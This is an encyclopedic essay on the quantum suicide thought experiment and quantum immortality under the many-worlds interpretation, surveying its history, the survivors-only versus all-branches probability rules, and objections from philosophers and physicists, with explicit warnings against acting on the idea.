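# Quantum suicide and quantum immortality under the many-worlds interpretation

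## The thought experiment and the argument drawn from it

Quantum suicide is a thought experiment in which a quantum measurement determines whether the experimenter lives or dies. If the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is true, every possible outcome of a measurement occurs, so some version of the experimenter survives however many times she repeats the procedure. Some authors conclude that she should expect to survive, and that surviving gives her evidence for many worlds. Quantum immortality extends this reasoning to every cause of death.

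Physicists and philosophers use the thought experiment to study what probability can mean in a theory where everything possible happens, and they warn against acting on it. The cosmologist Anthony Aguirre writes in *Cosmological Koans* (2019) that it would be "foolish (and selfish) in the extreme" to let the idea guide a life-and-death decision. Alexey Turchin, who defends a form of quantum immortality in *Forever and Again*, counts it among the strongest arguments against suicide and urges any reader considering suicide to seek professional help. Everettians, who accept the many-worlds interpretation, disagree about whether the argument works.

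### Superposition, collapse and branches

A quantum system can be in a superposition, a combination of states that would ordinarily exclude one another. The textbook example is the spin of a particle such as a silver atom. A physicist who measures the spin along a chosen axis always gets one of two results, "up" or "down", but before the measurement the atom may be in the state

$$\alpha\,|\text{up}\rangle + \beta\,|\text{down}\rangle.$$

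The numbers α and β are amplitudes, and their squared magnitudes add up to one. By the Born rule, the probability of observing each result is the squared magnitude of its amplitude. With α = β = 1/√2, up and down each have probability 1/2.

This account doesn't explain why every measurement seems to end with a single result, because the Schrödinger equation, which governs how quantum states change over time, never turns a superposition into just one of its terms. The older answer is that the state collapses at the moment of measurement. One term survives at random, with the probabilities given by the Born rule, and the rest of the state disappears.

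In 1935, Erwin Schrödinger imagined a cat in a sealed box whose life depends on a single quantum event. Applying the Schrödinger equation to the whole box gives a superposition of a living cat and a dead one. Bruce (2004) recounts in *Schrödinger's Rabbits* that Schrödinger meant the story as a criticism, because anyone who accepts that an atom has no definite state until somebody looks must accept the same of a cat.

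Hugh Everett proposed in 1957 that physicists drop the collapse and keep the Schrödinger equation for cats and people as well as atoms. An observer who measures the atom then joins its superposition. In one term the atom is up and she has seen "up"; in the other it is down and she has seen "down". Interaction with the surroundings, called decoherence, very quickly stops the two terms from affecting each other in any way she could notice, so they become branches, effectively separate courses of events. The cat is alive on one branch and dead on another before anybody opens the box. Tegmark (1997), in *The Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics*, insists that Everett never postulated a moment at which the world splits. There is one wave function throughout, and branches are a good approximate description of it.

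Branches differ in measure, which is the squared amplitude. Suppose an experiment has outcome A with measure 1/3 and outcome B with measure 2/3. Both happen, and the smaller measure of the A branch makes no difference to how life there feels. Lev Vaidman, in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2002, revised 2026), recovers the Born rule by postulating that an observer should give each outcome a probability proportional to the total measure of the branches that contain it. Because the theory is deterministic, the longest-running dispute about it is whether Everettians are justified in assuming this postulate or can derive it.

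In an ordinary quantum experiment, the person who runs it has a successor on each branch, a later version of her who remembers being her. On Vaidman's account, she cannot sensibly ask which successor she will be, since she corresponds to them all. In quantum suicide, however, she has no successor on one of the branches.

### Where the idea came from

Schrödinger described the cat from an outside observer's point of view. The physicist Euan Squires seems to have been the first to publish the puzzle from the point of view of the subject inside the experiment, in *The Mystery of the Quantum World* (1986). *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* (2025) sets out Squires's reasoning, which already contains most of the later argument. A player takes part in a game that either kills the player instantly or does nothing, depending on a quantum measurement. The player then is dead in one branch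 and alive in another. If there is no life after death, nobody can observe their own instant death, so the player can observe only survival, which therefore has a subjective probability of 1.

Others reached it independently. The roboticist Hans Moravec described it in 1987 and again in his book *Mind Children* (1988). Bruno Marchal, who came to it from theoretical computer science and the philosophy of mind, published it in French in 1988 and in English in 1991. Marchal (1999) wrote in the email *RE: Amoeba croaks* that as far as he knew he had been the first, and that he had found the idea in Moravec's book only afterwards. Squires's book predates both Moravec's and Marchal's accounts. The philosopher Huw Price discussed the case in 1997 and credited it to the physicist Dieter Zeh, a founder of decoherence theory.

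The version most people now discuss is Max Tegmark's, from a paper dated September 1997 and published in a journal in 1998. The paper followed a workshop where an informal poll gave 13 votes to Copenhagen, the traditional collapse view, and 8 to many worlds, with 18 people undecided or preferring another interpretation. Tegmark wanted to know whether any experiment with existing technology could distinguish Copenhagen from many worlds, and this was the only one he could think of.

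Everett never mentioned quantum immortality in writing, and two biographical accounts conflict on whether he believed in it. Shikhovtsev and Ford (2003), in *Biographical sketch of Hugh Everett III*, report that Everett firmly believed his theory guaranteed him immortality, because at each branching his consciousness would follow a path that does not lead to death. Their report relies on Keith Lynch's memories of Everett in 1979 and 1980. Peter Byrne searched archives and interviewed Everett's friends and colleagues, as Scientific American's *The Many Worlds of Hugh Everett* describes. In a 2010 biography, Byrne writes that Everett discussed quantum suicide in private but probably did not accept the immortality view, since all it guarantees is that most of one's copies die, "hardly a rational goal". Neither account is strong evidence, though Lynch was at least remembering Everett himself,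 while Byrne was inferring Everett's view from what a sensible person would want.

### Tegmark's quantum gun

The apparatus in Tegmark's paper is a "quantum gun". Each pull of the trigger measures the spin of a new particle in an equal superposition of up and down. The gun fires one bullet if the result is down and only clicks if it is up.

The experimenter begins with a control run, in which she puts a sandbag in front of the gun and has her assistant pull the trigger ten times. Collapse theorists and Everettians both predict an irregular mixture of bangs and clicks. On the Everettian view, each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences occurs on a branch of equal measure, and on nearly all branches the observer remembers something that looks like the record of a fair coin. Only one sequence consists of ten clicks. The control run shows that the gun works and why ordinary experiments could not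 distinguish the two views.

Then she takes the sandbag's place. After one pull the state is, on the many-worlds interpretation,

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,|\text{up}\rangle|\text{alive, heard a click}\rangle + \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,|\text{down}\rangle|\text{dead}\rangle.$$

Each term has measure 1/2. On a collapse theory, only one of them is ever real, and the experimenter is either alive or dead after the first pull. She should therefore expect to hear perhaps a click or two (the average is one) and then nothing. Tegmark argues that under many worlds, exactly one observer has perceptions both before and after the pull, and that observer hears a click. He concludes that the experimenter will hear "click" with certainty.

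For the forecast to hold, Tegmark requires the interval between the quantum event and the shot to be much shorter than the timescale of human perception, which he puts at about a hundredth of a second. With a longer delay, the woman would briefly be alive on the branch where the spin came out down, and she could learn what was about to happen. There too, she would have perceptions after the measurement, so a click would no longer be the only thing to perceive.

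Each further pull halves the measure of the branch on which she is alive, leaving 1/4 after two pulls and 1/1,024, or just under 0.1%, after ten. On that branch she has heard ten clicks in a row. Under a collapse theory, that result has a probability of 1/1,024, so Tegmark has her conclude that she has ruled out collapse at a confidence level of 1 − 0.5¹⁰, about 99.9%. She could reach the far stricter standard that physicists call ten sigma with fewer than eighty pulls. To confirm that the gun has not jammed, she can occasionally step aside and hear it begin firing again at irregular intervals.

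In branches with a combined measure of 1,023/1,024, her assistant watches her die. Even an assistant who hears ten clicks gains no evidence for many worlds, because an onlooker's chance of hearing them is 1 in 1,024 whichever interpretation is true. Tegmark concludes that an experimenter could convince herself of many worlds in this way but never convince anyone else. Sagona-Stophel (2023), in *Falsifiable Tests for Theories that Govern How an Individual's Conscious Experience Traverses...*, describes the same asymmetry in Schrödinger's box. If quantum immortality is correct, the cat survives with probability 1 from its own perspective, while whoever opens the box finds it alive with probability 1/2.

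### The argument, premise by premise

Tegmark moves from the state of the superposition to the forecast in a single sentence. Written out, the reasoning has four premises:

1. Every outcome occurs. After each pull there is a branch with a click and a branch with a shot.
2. Nobody experiences being dead.
3. After each pull the experimenter has exactly one successor, the version who heard the click.
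4. Expectations should follow successors. She should consider only the branches where she has a living successor, and rescale their measures so that they sum to one.

It follows that she should expect, with certainty, to hear a click, and after that another.

The many-worlds interpretation supplies premise 1, and the argument fails without it. Under a collapse theory she cannot experience death either, but after one pull of the trigger she has an even chance of having no successor anywhere, so no one is guaranteed to survive. Premise 2 amounts to Squires's assumption that there is no afterlife.

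Premise 3 requires a gun that shoots quickly enough and never merely injures her. Real equipment could fail to meet either condition, so *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* considers only idealised cases, in which no time passes between the branching and the observer's awareness of her fate. Other quantum events will divide the click branch further, but she has heard a click in all the resulting branches, so they count as one here.

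Nearly all of the controversy is about premise 4, the survivors-only rule. In ordinary life the rule makes no difference. If an experiment has outcomes A and B with measures 1/3 and 2/3 and the experimenter survives both, no branch is discarded and she should expect the usual Born probabilities. But if the outcomes are death with measure 1/2, A with 1/3 and B with 1/6, the death branch is discarded and the other measures are doubled. Under this rule, she should expect A with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3. In Tegmark's experiment, the only surviving branch has measure 1/2 after one pull, and dividing 1/2 by itself gives 1. After ten pulls the branch has measure 1/1,024, and dividing that by itself also gives 1, so the rule assigns survival a probability of 1 however small the surviving branch becomes.

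The Schrödinger equation does not require rescaling probabilities to the surviving branches. Sagona-Stophel treats certain survival as an extra law, a "no death rule" that someone would have to add to quantum mechanics, with the Born rule in force everywhere else. Marchal (2005), in *Re: Quantum Immortality and Information Flow*, instead derives it from a theory of mind, holding that if thinking is a form of computation, then a person who is instantly killed on one branch and lives on another has a first-person probability of 1 of living. A post on the forum LessWrong, *MWI, weird quantum experiments and future-directed continuity of conscious experience*, traces the conclusion to the picture of a "unique unbroken line of conscious experience" that must continue somewhere. That picture seems to explain why the survivors-only rule is tempting, but it is much less clear that it suits a theory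 in which people divide all the time. The competing all-branches rule counts every future branch by its measure, including those where the experimenter is dead, so she should expect to survive ten pulls with a probability of 1 in 1,024.

### What people conclude from it

*The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* separates two conclusions that Tegmark's paper treats as one. The prospective claim is that someone facing the experiment should be certain of surviving it. This claim affects choices as well as beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a version, discussed by the philosopher Peter J. Lewis in 2000, in which the survivor also receives a fortune. If only branches with a living successor count, a believer in many worlds should apparently accept the offer any number of times. Vaidman and most other Everettians reject this implication. Tegmark later gave up the prospective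 claim too, because the survivor's measure shrinks with every pull of the trigger.

The retrospective claim is that someone who has already survived has gained evidence for many worlds. It depends on a premise not included in the four above, which is that ten clicks were more to be expected if many worlds is true than if it is false. A person could consistently accept either claim and deny the other. The physicist Sean Carroll and the philosopher David Wallace argue mainly against the prospective claim, while the philosopher David Papineau explicitly rejects both.

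Quantum immortality extends this reasoning to any cause of death. The philosopher David Lewis set out the idea in a 2001 lecture. As Bruce explains it, some tiny physical difference could prevent a death right up to the last instant. The odds against such an escape might be of the order of 10¹⁰⁰ to 1, but under the many-worlds interpretation anything physically possible happens on some branch, and the survivors-only rule makes survival certain, however unlikely that branch was. Bruce reports that Huw Price, and by anecdote many others, had earlier welcomed this conclusion. It frightened Lewis, because a body can go on deteriorating without dying. Tegmark's apparatus guaranteed a sudden death with no intermediate states, but quantum immortality lacks that guarantee, and Tegmark has said that most accidents and common causes of death do not meet the conditions of the experiment.

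## Should an experimenter expect to survive?

The prospective claim depends on the survivors-only rule, and its best-known defences come from two philosophers who were not Everettians. Peter J. Lewis presented his in *What is it like to be Schrodinger's cat?* (2000) as an objection to the many-minds interpretation, a close relative of many worlds that describes branching in terms of an observer's minds. In his example, the experimenter can spend an hour in the box with Schrödinger's cat, where a quantum event with a 50% chance of occurring would kill everyone inside. If she refuses, she faces a significant chance of a punishment that is nasty but not life-threatening. Peter Lewis argues that she should get in if the theory is true, a conclusion he considers absurd.

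He does not dispute Everettian probability in general here. If she stays outside and bets on the cat, some of her successors will win and others will lose, and she can average over them by measure in the usual way. Inside the box, she has a successor in only one of the two outcomes, so he applies the survivors-only rule, and her 50% chance of emerging unharmed becomes 100%.

David Lewis argued for the same conclusion in his 2001 lecture, published in 2004. He reasoned that there is no experience of being dead, so nobody should expect it in the way they expect a pain or a click. Tegmark gave a related reason in his 1997 paper. Physicists can always get the right answer by converting amplitudes into probabilities at the moment when the observer becomes aware of the result. A dead observer never becomes aware of the result, so Tegmark held that the usual method does not apply to her.

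### The box with numbers

This is a reason to enter the box only if her expectations also determine how she weighs her choices. Suppose she rates death at −1000, the punishment at −10 and everything else at 0, and she has a 50% chance of being punished if she refuses.

| | Entering | Refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors-only rule | 1 × 0 = 0 | ½ × (−10) + ½ × 0 = −5 |
| All-branches rule | ½ × (−1000) + ½ × 0 = −500 | ½ × (−10) + ½ × 0 = −5 |

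The survivors-only calculation excludes the −1000, so entering would score 0 whether she rated death at −20 or −1,000,000, and whether the chance of death was 1% or 99.9%. Under the all-branches rule, she should refuse if she rates death as worse than −10, which is also the right advice if she has only one future.

Discarding a branch is different from giving it a value of zero. Suppose the experimenter will have a headache worth −8 if she survives. If she discards the death branch, as the survivors-only rule requires, entering the box is worth −8 and she should refuse. If she keeps the branch and values it at zero, entering is worth −4 and she should get in.

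If the box's bad outcome were non-lethal but, to her, exactly as bad as death (−1000), both rules would score entering at −500. The survivors-only rule therefore rates the lethal box 500 points above the non-lethal one, which is odd because she considers the two outcomes equally bad. A defender has to reply that she can't properly put death on the same scale as things she would live through, and most of the dispute is about that claim.

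### Papineau's objections

In *Why you don’t want to get in the box with Schrödinger’s cat* (2003), a reply to Peter Lewis, David Papineau compares the two rules and asks why anyone would choose the survivors-only one. He can think of three possible reasons and rejects them all.

One argument for disregarding outcomes in which the experimenter dies is that only experiences have value, so an outcome without experiences has none. Papineau replies that he can sensibly care whether his secret garden flourishes after his death, even if nobody will ever see it. Even if only experiences have value, a future that contains valuable experiences is better than one that lacks them, and a decision needs only that comparison. His best point is that the reasoning would work just as well without many worlds. If death counts for nothing, a person with a single future should get into the box too, since she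 has something to gain and nothing to lose, but nobody accepts that conclusion.

Mark O'Brien defends the prospective claim in *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*. He agrees that this reason fails, but he thinks Papineau has stated the survivors-only premise too broadly, and he restricts it to the value a person gets from her own experiences. She can then care about gardens and bereaved relatives on every branch, and still consider only her living successors when she asks how things will go for her. This answers the garden example, but it also makes the prospective claim a much weaker guide to action, because almost everyone facing death cares about something besides their own experiences.

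The next possible reason to expect survival is that the survivor will be certain of having survived. Papineau calls this reasoning premature renormalisation. The successor who steps out of the box after the hour should assign survival a probability of 100%, because she is on a branch where it has happened. But the woman deciding whether to get in is not on that branch yet. For her, the objective probability is 50%, and her expectations should match it.

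O'Brien objects that many worlds contains no objective probabilities for the experimenter to match. Every outcome happens, each with a certain measure, and the question is how those measures should determine her expectations. He is right that Papineau assumes an answer. But the survivors-only rule assumes nearly the same one, since it uses measures to set expectations among the surviving branches. Its defender needs to explain why measure should guide expectations among those branches but not in the branches where the experimenter is dead.

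The last possibility is that the death branch does not exist. Some many-minds theorists worry that the wave function has no natural division into branches, and that only minds can pick one out. If so, there may be no branches without minds, and the two rules give the same answer because there is no death branch to discard. Papineau accepts that it would then be reasonable to get in. But he points out that Peter Lewis means his argument to apply to many worlds too, where decoherence produces the branches whether or not anybody is there. Many-minds theorists can also accept this account of branches. Even if minds make branches, other people's minds could sustain the one where the experimenter dies, as the assistant's would in Tegmark's experiment. An action would then count as harmless only if it left no minds at all, which Papineau finds no more reassuring.

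David Lewis thought that if the conclusion did follow from many worlds, it would be a reason to wish the theory false, but not to believe it false. Papineau goes a little further. Our decision-making habits presumably evolved because they served our ancestors' interests, so he counts it against a theory if the theory implies that very different habits would have served them much better.

### What happens to the measure

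In *Probability and the Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Theory* (2001), Lev Vaidman replies to Peter Lewis that the large measure of the worlds in which the player's successors are dead is a good reason not to play. His reply relies on an account of what probability means in a deterministic theory. In his thought experiment, someone takes a sleeping pill before a quantum measurement, and her assistants move her to one of two identical rooms depending on the result. Each successor wakes in a definite room but doesn't know which. This is self-locating uncertainty, and each successor should set her credence about which room she is in by the measures of the branches.

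The method doesn't apply directly to the death branch, because a dead successor never wakes up to wonder where she is. Vaidman accepts that instant death makes the probability rule harder to establish, but thinks it is natural to apply the rule here too once it has been justified in so many other situations. Betting by measure remains a postulate for him, as he repeats in *All is Psi* (2016). His answer therefore shows that an Everettian can consistently refuse to play, and gives her a simple rule for doing so, but it doesn't show that someone who rejects the postulate for this one case has contradicted herself.

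Jacques Mallah (2009), in *Many-Worlds Interpretations Can Not Imply 'Quantum Immortality'*, tries to explain where the survivors-only rule goes wrong. He thinks that people confuse measure with probability. For him, measure is the amount of consciousness that has a given experience, and the "effective probability" of an outcome is a ratio:

$$\text{effective probability} = \frac{\text{measure of consciousness that sees the outcome}}{\text{total measure of consciousness}}.$$

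In an ordinary experiment, the total measure of the branches containing a living experimenter stays the same, so probability and measure rise and fall together and there is no need to distinguish them. In quantum suicide, that total falls with every pull of the trigger. The ratio of surviving measure to the total stays at 1 only because both shrink together, and no consciousness moves from the dead branches to the living one.

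Paul Tappenden defended Peter Lewis against Papineau by arguing that, when death is a possible outcome, a person's expectations may "part company" with the measures of the branches. Mallah replies that this would matter only if the consciousness on the surviving branch increased when the experimenter died elsewhere, and branches don't influence one another in that way. He adds that if the click branch alone held as much consciousness as existed before the pull, then an ordinary spin measurement, which leaves a living observer on both branches, would double the total.

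Mallah also imagines a universe so large that it contains many planets with identical copies of the experimenter, each playing with an ordinary gun. Half of the copies die. If the deaths take several minutes, the game was clearly a bad idea, because for those minutes some copies know that they are dying. Instant deaths would leave the survivors in exactly the same physical state. He concludes that instant death can't make the result good, since it doesn't help the survivors and just as many people die.

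This is a good argument that the experimenter loses measure, but Mallah makes a large concession about whether the experimenter must mind the loss. He accepts that no utility function is correct or incorrect, and relies instead on what people want. He writes that in his many discussions with believers in the quantum suicide argument, he always concluded that they did want more measure and had not realised they would lose it. This is weak evidence about people in general, though it fits his view that the mistake usually comes from confusion rather than unusual values. He also warns that people might act on the belief and die.

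For a similar reason, Tegmark gave up the claim that the experimenter should expect to survive. In *Our Mathematical Universe* (2014), he argues that because the branches where she survives have a smaller measure, she is less likely to find herself on one of them than at the earlier time when she was setting up the experiment, so she should expect only the normal chance of survival. This inference is weaker than it looks because it compares two periods of her life, and an experimenter who already knows which period she is in is asking a different question.

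Accounts of Tegmark's position conflict less than they seem to. O'Brien (2025) lists him among those who think the experimenter should always expect to survive, but cites only his original paper, which his 2014 book supersedes. In *Tegmark's Vast Math*, a review of that book, Robin Hanson reports that Tegmark thinks someone who survives many rounds should believe in many worlds. Tegmark could keep that view after giving up the claim that the experimenter should always expect to survive.

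The argument also assumes that the wave function can be divided without limit. Each pull halves the surviving branch's measure, so survival is certain over an unlimited number of pulls only if the halving can continue forever. Tegmark (2015), in *Infinity Is a Beautiful Concept*, calls the existence of anything truly infinite in nature an "untested assumption". If there is a smallest possible amplitude, a long enough run of pulls would leave no survivor in any branch, though ten or even eighty pulls might still be well within the limit.

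### The other Everettians, and a change of target

David Deutsch, who did much to develop the modern many-worlds interpretation, writes in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that the quantum suicide argument assumes decision-makers should ignore the histories in which they are absent. He says quantum theory does not supply this assumption, and he guesses that it is false.

In *Something Deeply Hidden* (2019), Sean Carroll objects that an experimenter's survival on one branch does not compensate the version who dies on another. Once a person has branched, her successors are different people, and one who loses a dollar is not comforted because another has won a million. Many people also find the prospect of sudden oblivion upsetting in itself, apart from any grief it causes, and Carroll sees no reason why that should change when the oblivion is on one branch of several.

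David Wallace's objections are the most technical. He and Deutsch derive the Born rule from axioms about rational choice, and Wallace argues in *The Emergent Multiverse* (2012) that anyone who prefers certain life to certain death must rationally prefer life on the high-measure branches and death on the low-measure ones to the reverse. He concedes that his objections "fall short of being a knock-down refutation" because death is philosophically complicated.

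Peter Lewis later changed his diagnosis of the immortality argument. In *Quantum Ontology* (2016), he concludes that many worlds, insofar as it is viable at all, does not entail that anyone should expect to live forever. He now thinks the argument depends on branch counting, in which an observer asks which branch she will end up on and treats the branches as equally likely. Branch counting conflicts with experiment: if outcome A has measure 1/3 and B has 2/3, counting one branch for each gives probabilities of 1/2 and 1/2, but physicists observe frequencies of 1/3 and 2/3.

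This defeats one argument for the conclusion, but the rule he proposed in 2000 does not count branches. It rescales the Born measures, so it gives the right answer in every experiment that the observer is sure to survive. He has, however, undermined the picture that makes the rule attractive, in which a self travels down one branch and cannot travel down a branch where the observer does not survive.

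### Any delay changes the answer

Tegmark required only that the gun fire before the experimenter could notice the result, a condition that Bruce reprints. Charles Sebens argued in 2015 that this isn't enough, because if any time passes between the branching and the death, there are two copies of her during that time, only one of whom will live. Neither can affect the other, and neither knows which she is. Each could assign a credence to being the one who lives, but Sebens sees no reason for either to be certain.

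The interval between the measurement and any shot can be too short for thought. Even so, a survivor can work out afterwards that, if the outcomes had equal measure, her credence in survival during that interval should have been 50%. She could also have worked this out before the gun was connected. It would be strange for her to be certain of surviving while knowing that, a hundredth of a second later, every version of her ought to put the chance at 50%.

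O'Brien calls this "a powerful objection" and avoids it by changing the example. Physicists have considered the possibility that empty space is not in its lowest energy state. If so, a random quantum event could start a bubble of lower-energy vacuum, which would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached before anyone could see it coming. If branching also spreads no faster than light, it would reach the experimenter at the same moment as the bubble, leaving no time between branching and death in which to be uncertain.

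If branching instead happens everywhere at once, she may have been on a doomed branch for billions of years, and Sebens's objection applies again. O'Brien notes that Sebens and Carroll themselves think there is no fact about which description is right. So the objection defeats the prospective claim for Tegmark's gun and for any apparatus that takes time to work, and the claim holds at most in an idealised case. Even there it looks fragile, because a delay of a billionth of a second would lower the experimenter's expectation of survival from 1 to 1/2 without changing what happens to her on either branch.

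### Two questions about the future

O'Brien defends his view by arguing that the two sides are answering different questions. "What should I expect to happen?" is about the world, and the Born rule answers it by assigning measure 1/2 each to a branch with a death and a branch with a click. "In which futures should I expect to find myself?" is about the experimenter's experience, and he takes it to mean "Given that I will have successors, what will they find?" Branches without a successor are then irrelevant, and leaving them out does not alter the Born rule.

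He compares it to someone asking what sort of home she could provide if she had a child. Where she would live if she stayed childless does not affect the answer. This fairly explains how a person could say "I will certainly hear a click" without making a mistake about physics. But knowing what home a child would have does not settle whether to have one, because that decision requires comparing the futures with a child to the futures without. The experimenter outside the box faces the same sort of decision, so an answer that assumes she has a successor leaves out the comparison she needs to make.

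She could insist that, for her own sake, she cares only about the conditional question. O'Brien argues that the proofs of the Born rule can't show her to be irrational. Deutsch and Wallace begin with an agent who has preferences over a set of possible rewards, and derive how she must weigh them. Their proofs take that set as given, so they can't settle whether oblivion belongs in it. Wallace could add an axiom requiring rational agents to count every branch, but O'Brien thinks this would be arbitrary, and a poor fit with a theory whose appeal is that it assumes so little. This seems right, and it explains Wallace's concession. But it supports a much weaker claim than Tegmark's original one, because the experimenter may expect to survive if she has decided that only her living successors count, but that expectation no longer follows from physics.

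O'Brien then tries to show that people would decide that way. He imagines a future society that has run a new kind of fusion reactor for more than twenty years. It then discovers that the reactors should be triggering vacuum decay so often that everyone ought to die within five minutes. The inhabitants come to accept that many worlds is true and that they are among the rare survivors. He predicts that many would be terrified at first, but that the terror would fade as the years passed and nothing seemed to happen, and most would come to expect survival. He takes this as a reason to prefer the survivors-only attitude, since it is the one people could tolerate.

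The prediction is plausible, but it describes only the survivors. Anyone who has survived for decades will find it hard to stay afraid, whether or not the fear was justified, and in branches that make up nearly all the measure, nobody is left to be reassured. O'Brien admits that his characters may have a bias towards expecting things to stay normal, but argues that what people can live with is still a sensible test where no objective answer exists. That test measures how comfortable a belief is, so it gives the woman outside the box no new reason to get in.

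A commenter on the LessWrong post *The map of quantum big world immortality* accepts, for the sake of argument, that whenever someone seems to die, there are branches where they don't, but asks why that is more interesting than the fact that there are always very improbable ways of not dying. One possible answer is that a person is like a book, which exists as long as one copy does. On that view, a measure of 1/1,024 is as good as a measure of 1, and the experimenter loses nothing by playing.

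But hardly anyone treats measure that way when all of their successors will be alive. Suppose a believer in many worlds can choose between a fortune on 999 parts in 1,000 of the measure and a fortune on one part in 1,000, with poverty on the rest. She takes the first, although both options guarantee that some successor is rich. She cares how much of her future goes well, and the book comparison gives her no reason to stop caring when the alternative to a good future is death.

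## What survival would show, and what it means for estimating risk

Suppose the experimenter gives many worlds a credence of 1% before she begins, and then hears ten clicks in a row. According to the retrospective claim, she now has strong evidence for the theory. She can check this with Bayes' rule by comparing the probability of her evidence under many worlds with its probability under a collapse theory.

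If her evidence is "some version of me survives ten rounds", many worlds makes it certain and a collapse theory gives it a probability of 1/1,024. Her new credence in many worlds is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 1}{0.01 \times 1 + 0.99 \times \frac{1}{1024}} \approx 0.91.$$

Seven clicks would have been enough to raise her credence in many-worlds above 50%. But if her evidence is "I am the survivor", and this has a probability of 1/1,024 under both theories, the likelihoods cancel and her credence stays at 1%.

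The assistant stays at 1% because his chance of hearing ten clicks is the same under either theory. In *Quantum Immortality and Non-Classical Logic*, Phillip Wilson (2020) accepts the asymmetry and concludes that the experimenter can test many worlds privately. But after the tenth click, she and her assistant are in the same room with the same records and can tell each other everything they know. It is hard to see what she could know that justifies 91% if he is right to stay at 1%.

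The "some version of me" reading may also prove too much. In the control run, with a sandbag in front of the gun, she hears a particular sequence of ten bangs and clicks. A collapse theory gives that sequence a probability of 1/1,024, while many worlds makes it certain that some version of her hears it. By the same calculation, any ten spin measurements would raise her confidence in many worlds to 91%, even without the gun. A defender of the retrospective claim has to explain why the evidence should be described this way only when the alternative is death, and not when it is a bang.

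### Some survivor, or this one

Papineau (2004), in *David Lewis and Schrödinger's Cat*, argues that Everettians have a coherent account of probability. According to Mark O'Brien's *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, Papineau holds that the survivor learns "I am the survivor". When Papineau measures a spin and gets "up", many worlds guarantees that some version of him gets that result, but not that he will be the one, so the result doesn't confirm the theory. He thinks survival doesn't confirm it either, for the same reason.

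O'Brien compares this to a dispute in cosmology. Almost any significant change to the constants of physics would apparently have made life impossible, and some philosophers explain this fine-tuning by supposing that there are many universes with different constants. In 2000 Roger White objected that other universes don't make *this* universe more likely to permit life, only make it likely that some universe does. He thinks we should use the more specific evidence, that this universe permits life. O'Brien argues that Papineau's argument succeeds if and only if White's "This Universe" objection does. Papineau's argument would then be hard to reconcile with his own statement that a multiverse could explain fine-tuning, which Carroll and, more tentatively, Wallace have also said.

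The cases differ because the experimenter exists before the experiment and can estimate her chance of hearing ten clicks, whereas nobody existed beforehand to estimate the chance that this universe would permit life. O'Brien replies that White's defenders also treat the existence of this universe as background knowledge, and that both moves depend on what "I" or "this universe" refers to. Still, someone could reject White's argument because there was no earlier forecast to update in the cosmological case, and yet accept Papineau's.

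### People who split

Whether the experimenter's forecast makes sense may depend on what happens to a person when the world branches. Derek Parfit held that there are no facts about personal identity beyond the physical and psychological ones. If two successors both remember being her, both continue her equally well, and it is a mistake to ask which is really her. Theodore Sider reaches a similar result by treating "I" as referring to a momentary stage of a person. That stage can truly say "I will be her" of each successor, although neither successor can say it of the other. David Lewis held that there were two people all along, exactly alike until the measurement, and that each has only one future.

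O'Brien argues that Papineau needs David Lewis's view. If Parfit or Sider is right, the only person who can say "I" after ten rounds is the survivor, so "I am the survivor" is a tautology and she learns nothing from it. After an ordinary measurement, by contrast, there are two successors, and she learns which of them she is. This would also explain why the control run is no evidence for many worlds. On David Lewis's view, we can think of 1,024 women starting the game, each with a fixed fate that she doesn't know. The survivor learns that she was the lucky one, and this discovery is no more likely under many worlds than under collapse. But the view requires a hidden fact that distinguishes people who are alike in every observable way, and O'Brien expects Everettians who want nothing in their theory beyond the wave function to reject such a fact.

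Papineau probably doesn't have to suppose that there is a hidden fact about who the experimenter is either. In *A thirder and an Everettian*, Papineau and Durà-Vilà list his 2004 paper among those that allow a person to have credences below 1 about her future branches even if she knows everything about them. The experimenter can then give ten clicks a probability of 1/1,024 in advance. When she hears them, she updates from that number and stays at 1%. This requires the all-branches rule, which O'Brien rejects, but that disagreement is about expectations, not identity.

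In ordinary updating, how strongly survival supports a theory depends on how probable each theory made it beforehand. Someone who gives survival a probability of 1/1,024 under either theory, and then treats it as strong evidence for one of them, is not updating in this way. Tegmark's later position, that one should not expect to survive but that survival would support many worlds, seems to have this problem.

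A puzzle about branching gives another reason to doubt that so much can depend on identity. Alastair Wilson (2017), in *The Quantum Doomsday Argument*, distinguishes overlapping worlds, which share a past and then split, from diverging worlds, which are always separate but alike at first. The physics fits both descriptions. Suppose worlds overlap and every branch splits in two each second. After *n* seconds there are 2ⁿ branches, more than at all the earlier steps combined, so a person who thinks she is equally likely to be living in any of these moments should think she is near the end of her life. If worlds diverge, there are as many early moments as late ones, and the conclusion doesn't follow.

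Alastair Wilson is suspicious of using this kind of reasoning to settle a metaphysical question that the physics leaves open, and he ultimately rejects the argument for diverging worlds. O'Brien's argument deserves similar suspicion. If ten clicks raised the experimenter's credence to 91% on one description of the wave function but left it at 1% on another, her conclusion would depend more on her choice of description than on the experiment.

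### Hazards that leave no observers

A survivor should also consider that the gun may have jammed. Suppose she initially thought there was a 1% chance of this. If her evidence is "I am the survivor", ten clicks were certain with a jammed gun and had a probability of 1/1,024 with a working one, so she should now be 91% confident that it jammed. But if she already believes in many worlds and her evidence is only that some version of her survived, she has learned nothing about the gun. In Tegmark's thought experiment, she can test the gun by moving out of its line of fire. Humanity can't move out of the way of an asteroid or a supervolcano, so the question of what survival shows also arises when scientists use the Earth's long survival to estimate natural risks.

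Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, argue that almost four billion years of life on Earth don't show that planet-sterilising catastrophes are rare. Even if something sterilised a typical cosmic neighbourhood every 10,000 years and the Earth had been extraordinarily lucky, observers would still find themselves on a planet that had escaped. This observation selection effect needs only enough planets for some to be lucky, whether or not many worlds is true. Tegmark and Bostrom say our future would be bleak if catastrophes were that frequent, whereas quantum immortality adds the claim that we should expect our luck to continue.

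Researchers can get round the selection effect by looking for evidence that doesn't depend on our own survival. If black holes or strange matter regularly destroyed planets, astronomers should see the results elsewhere, yet the other planets of the solar system have lasted 4.6 billion years. Vacuum decay is harder to rule out this way, because nobody can see it destroy another planet before it reaches them too.

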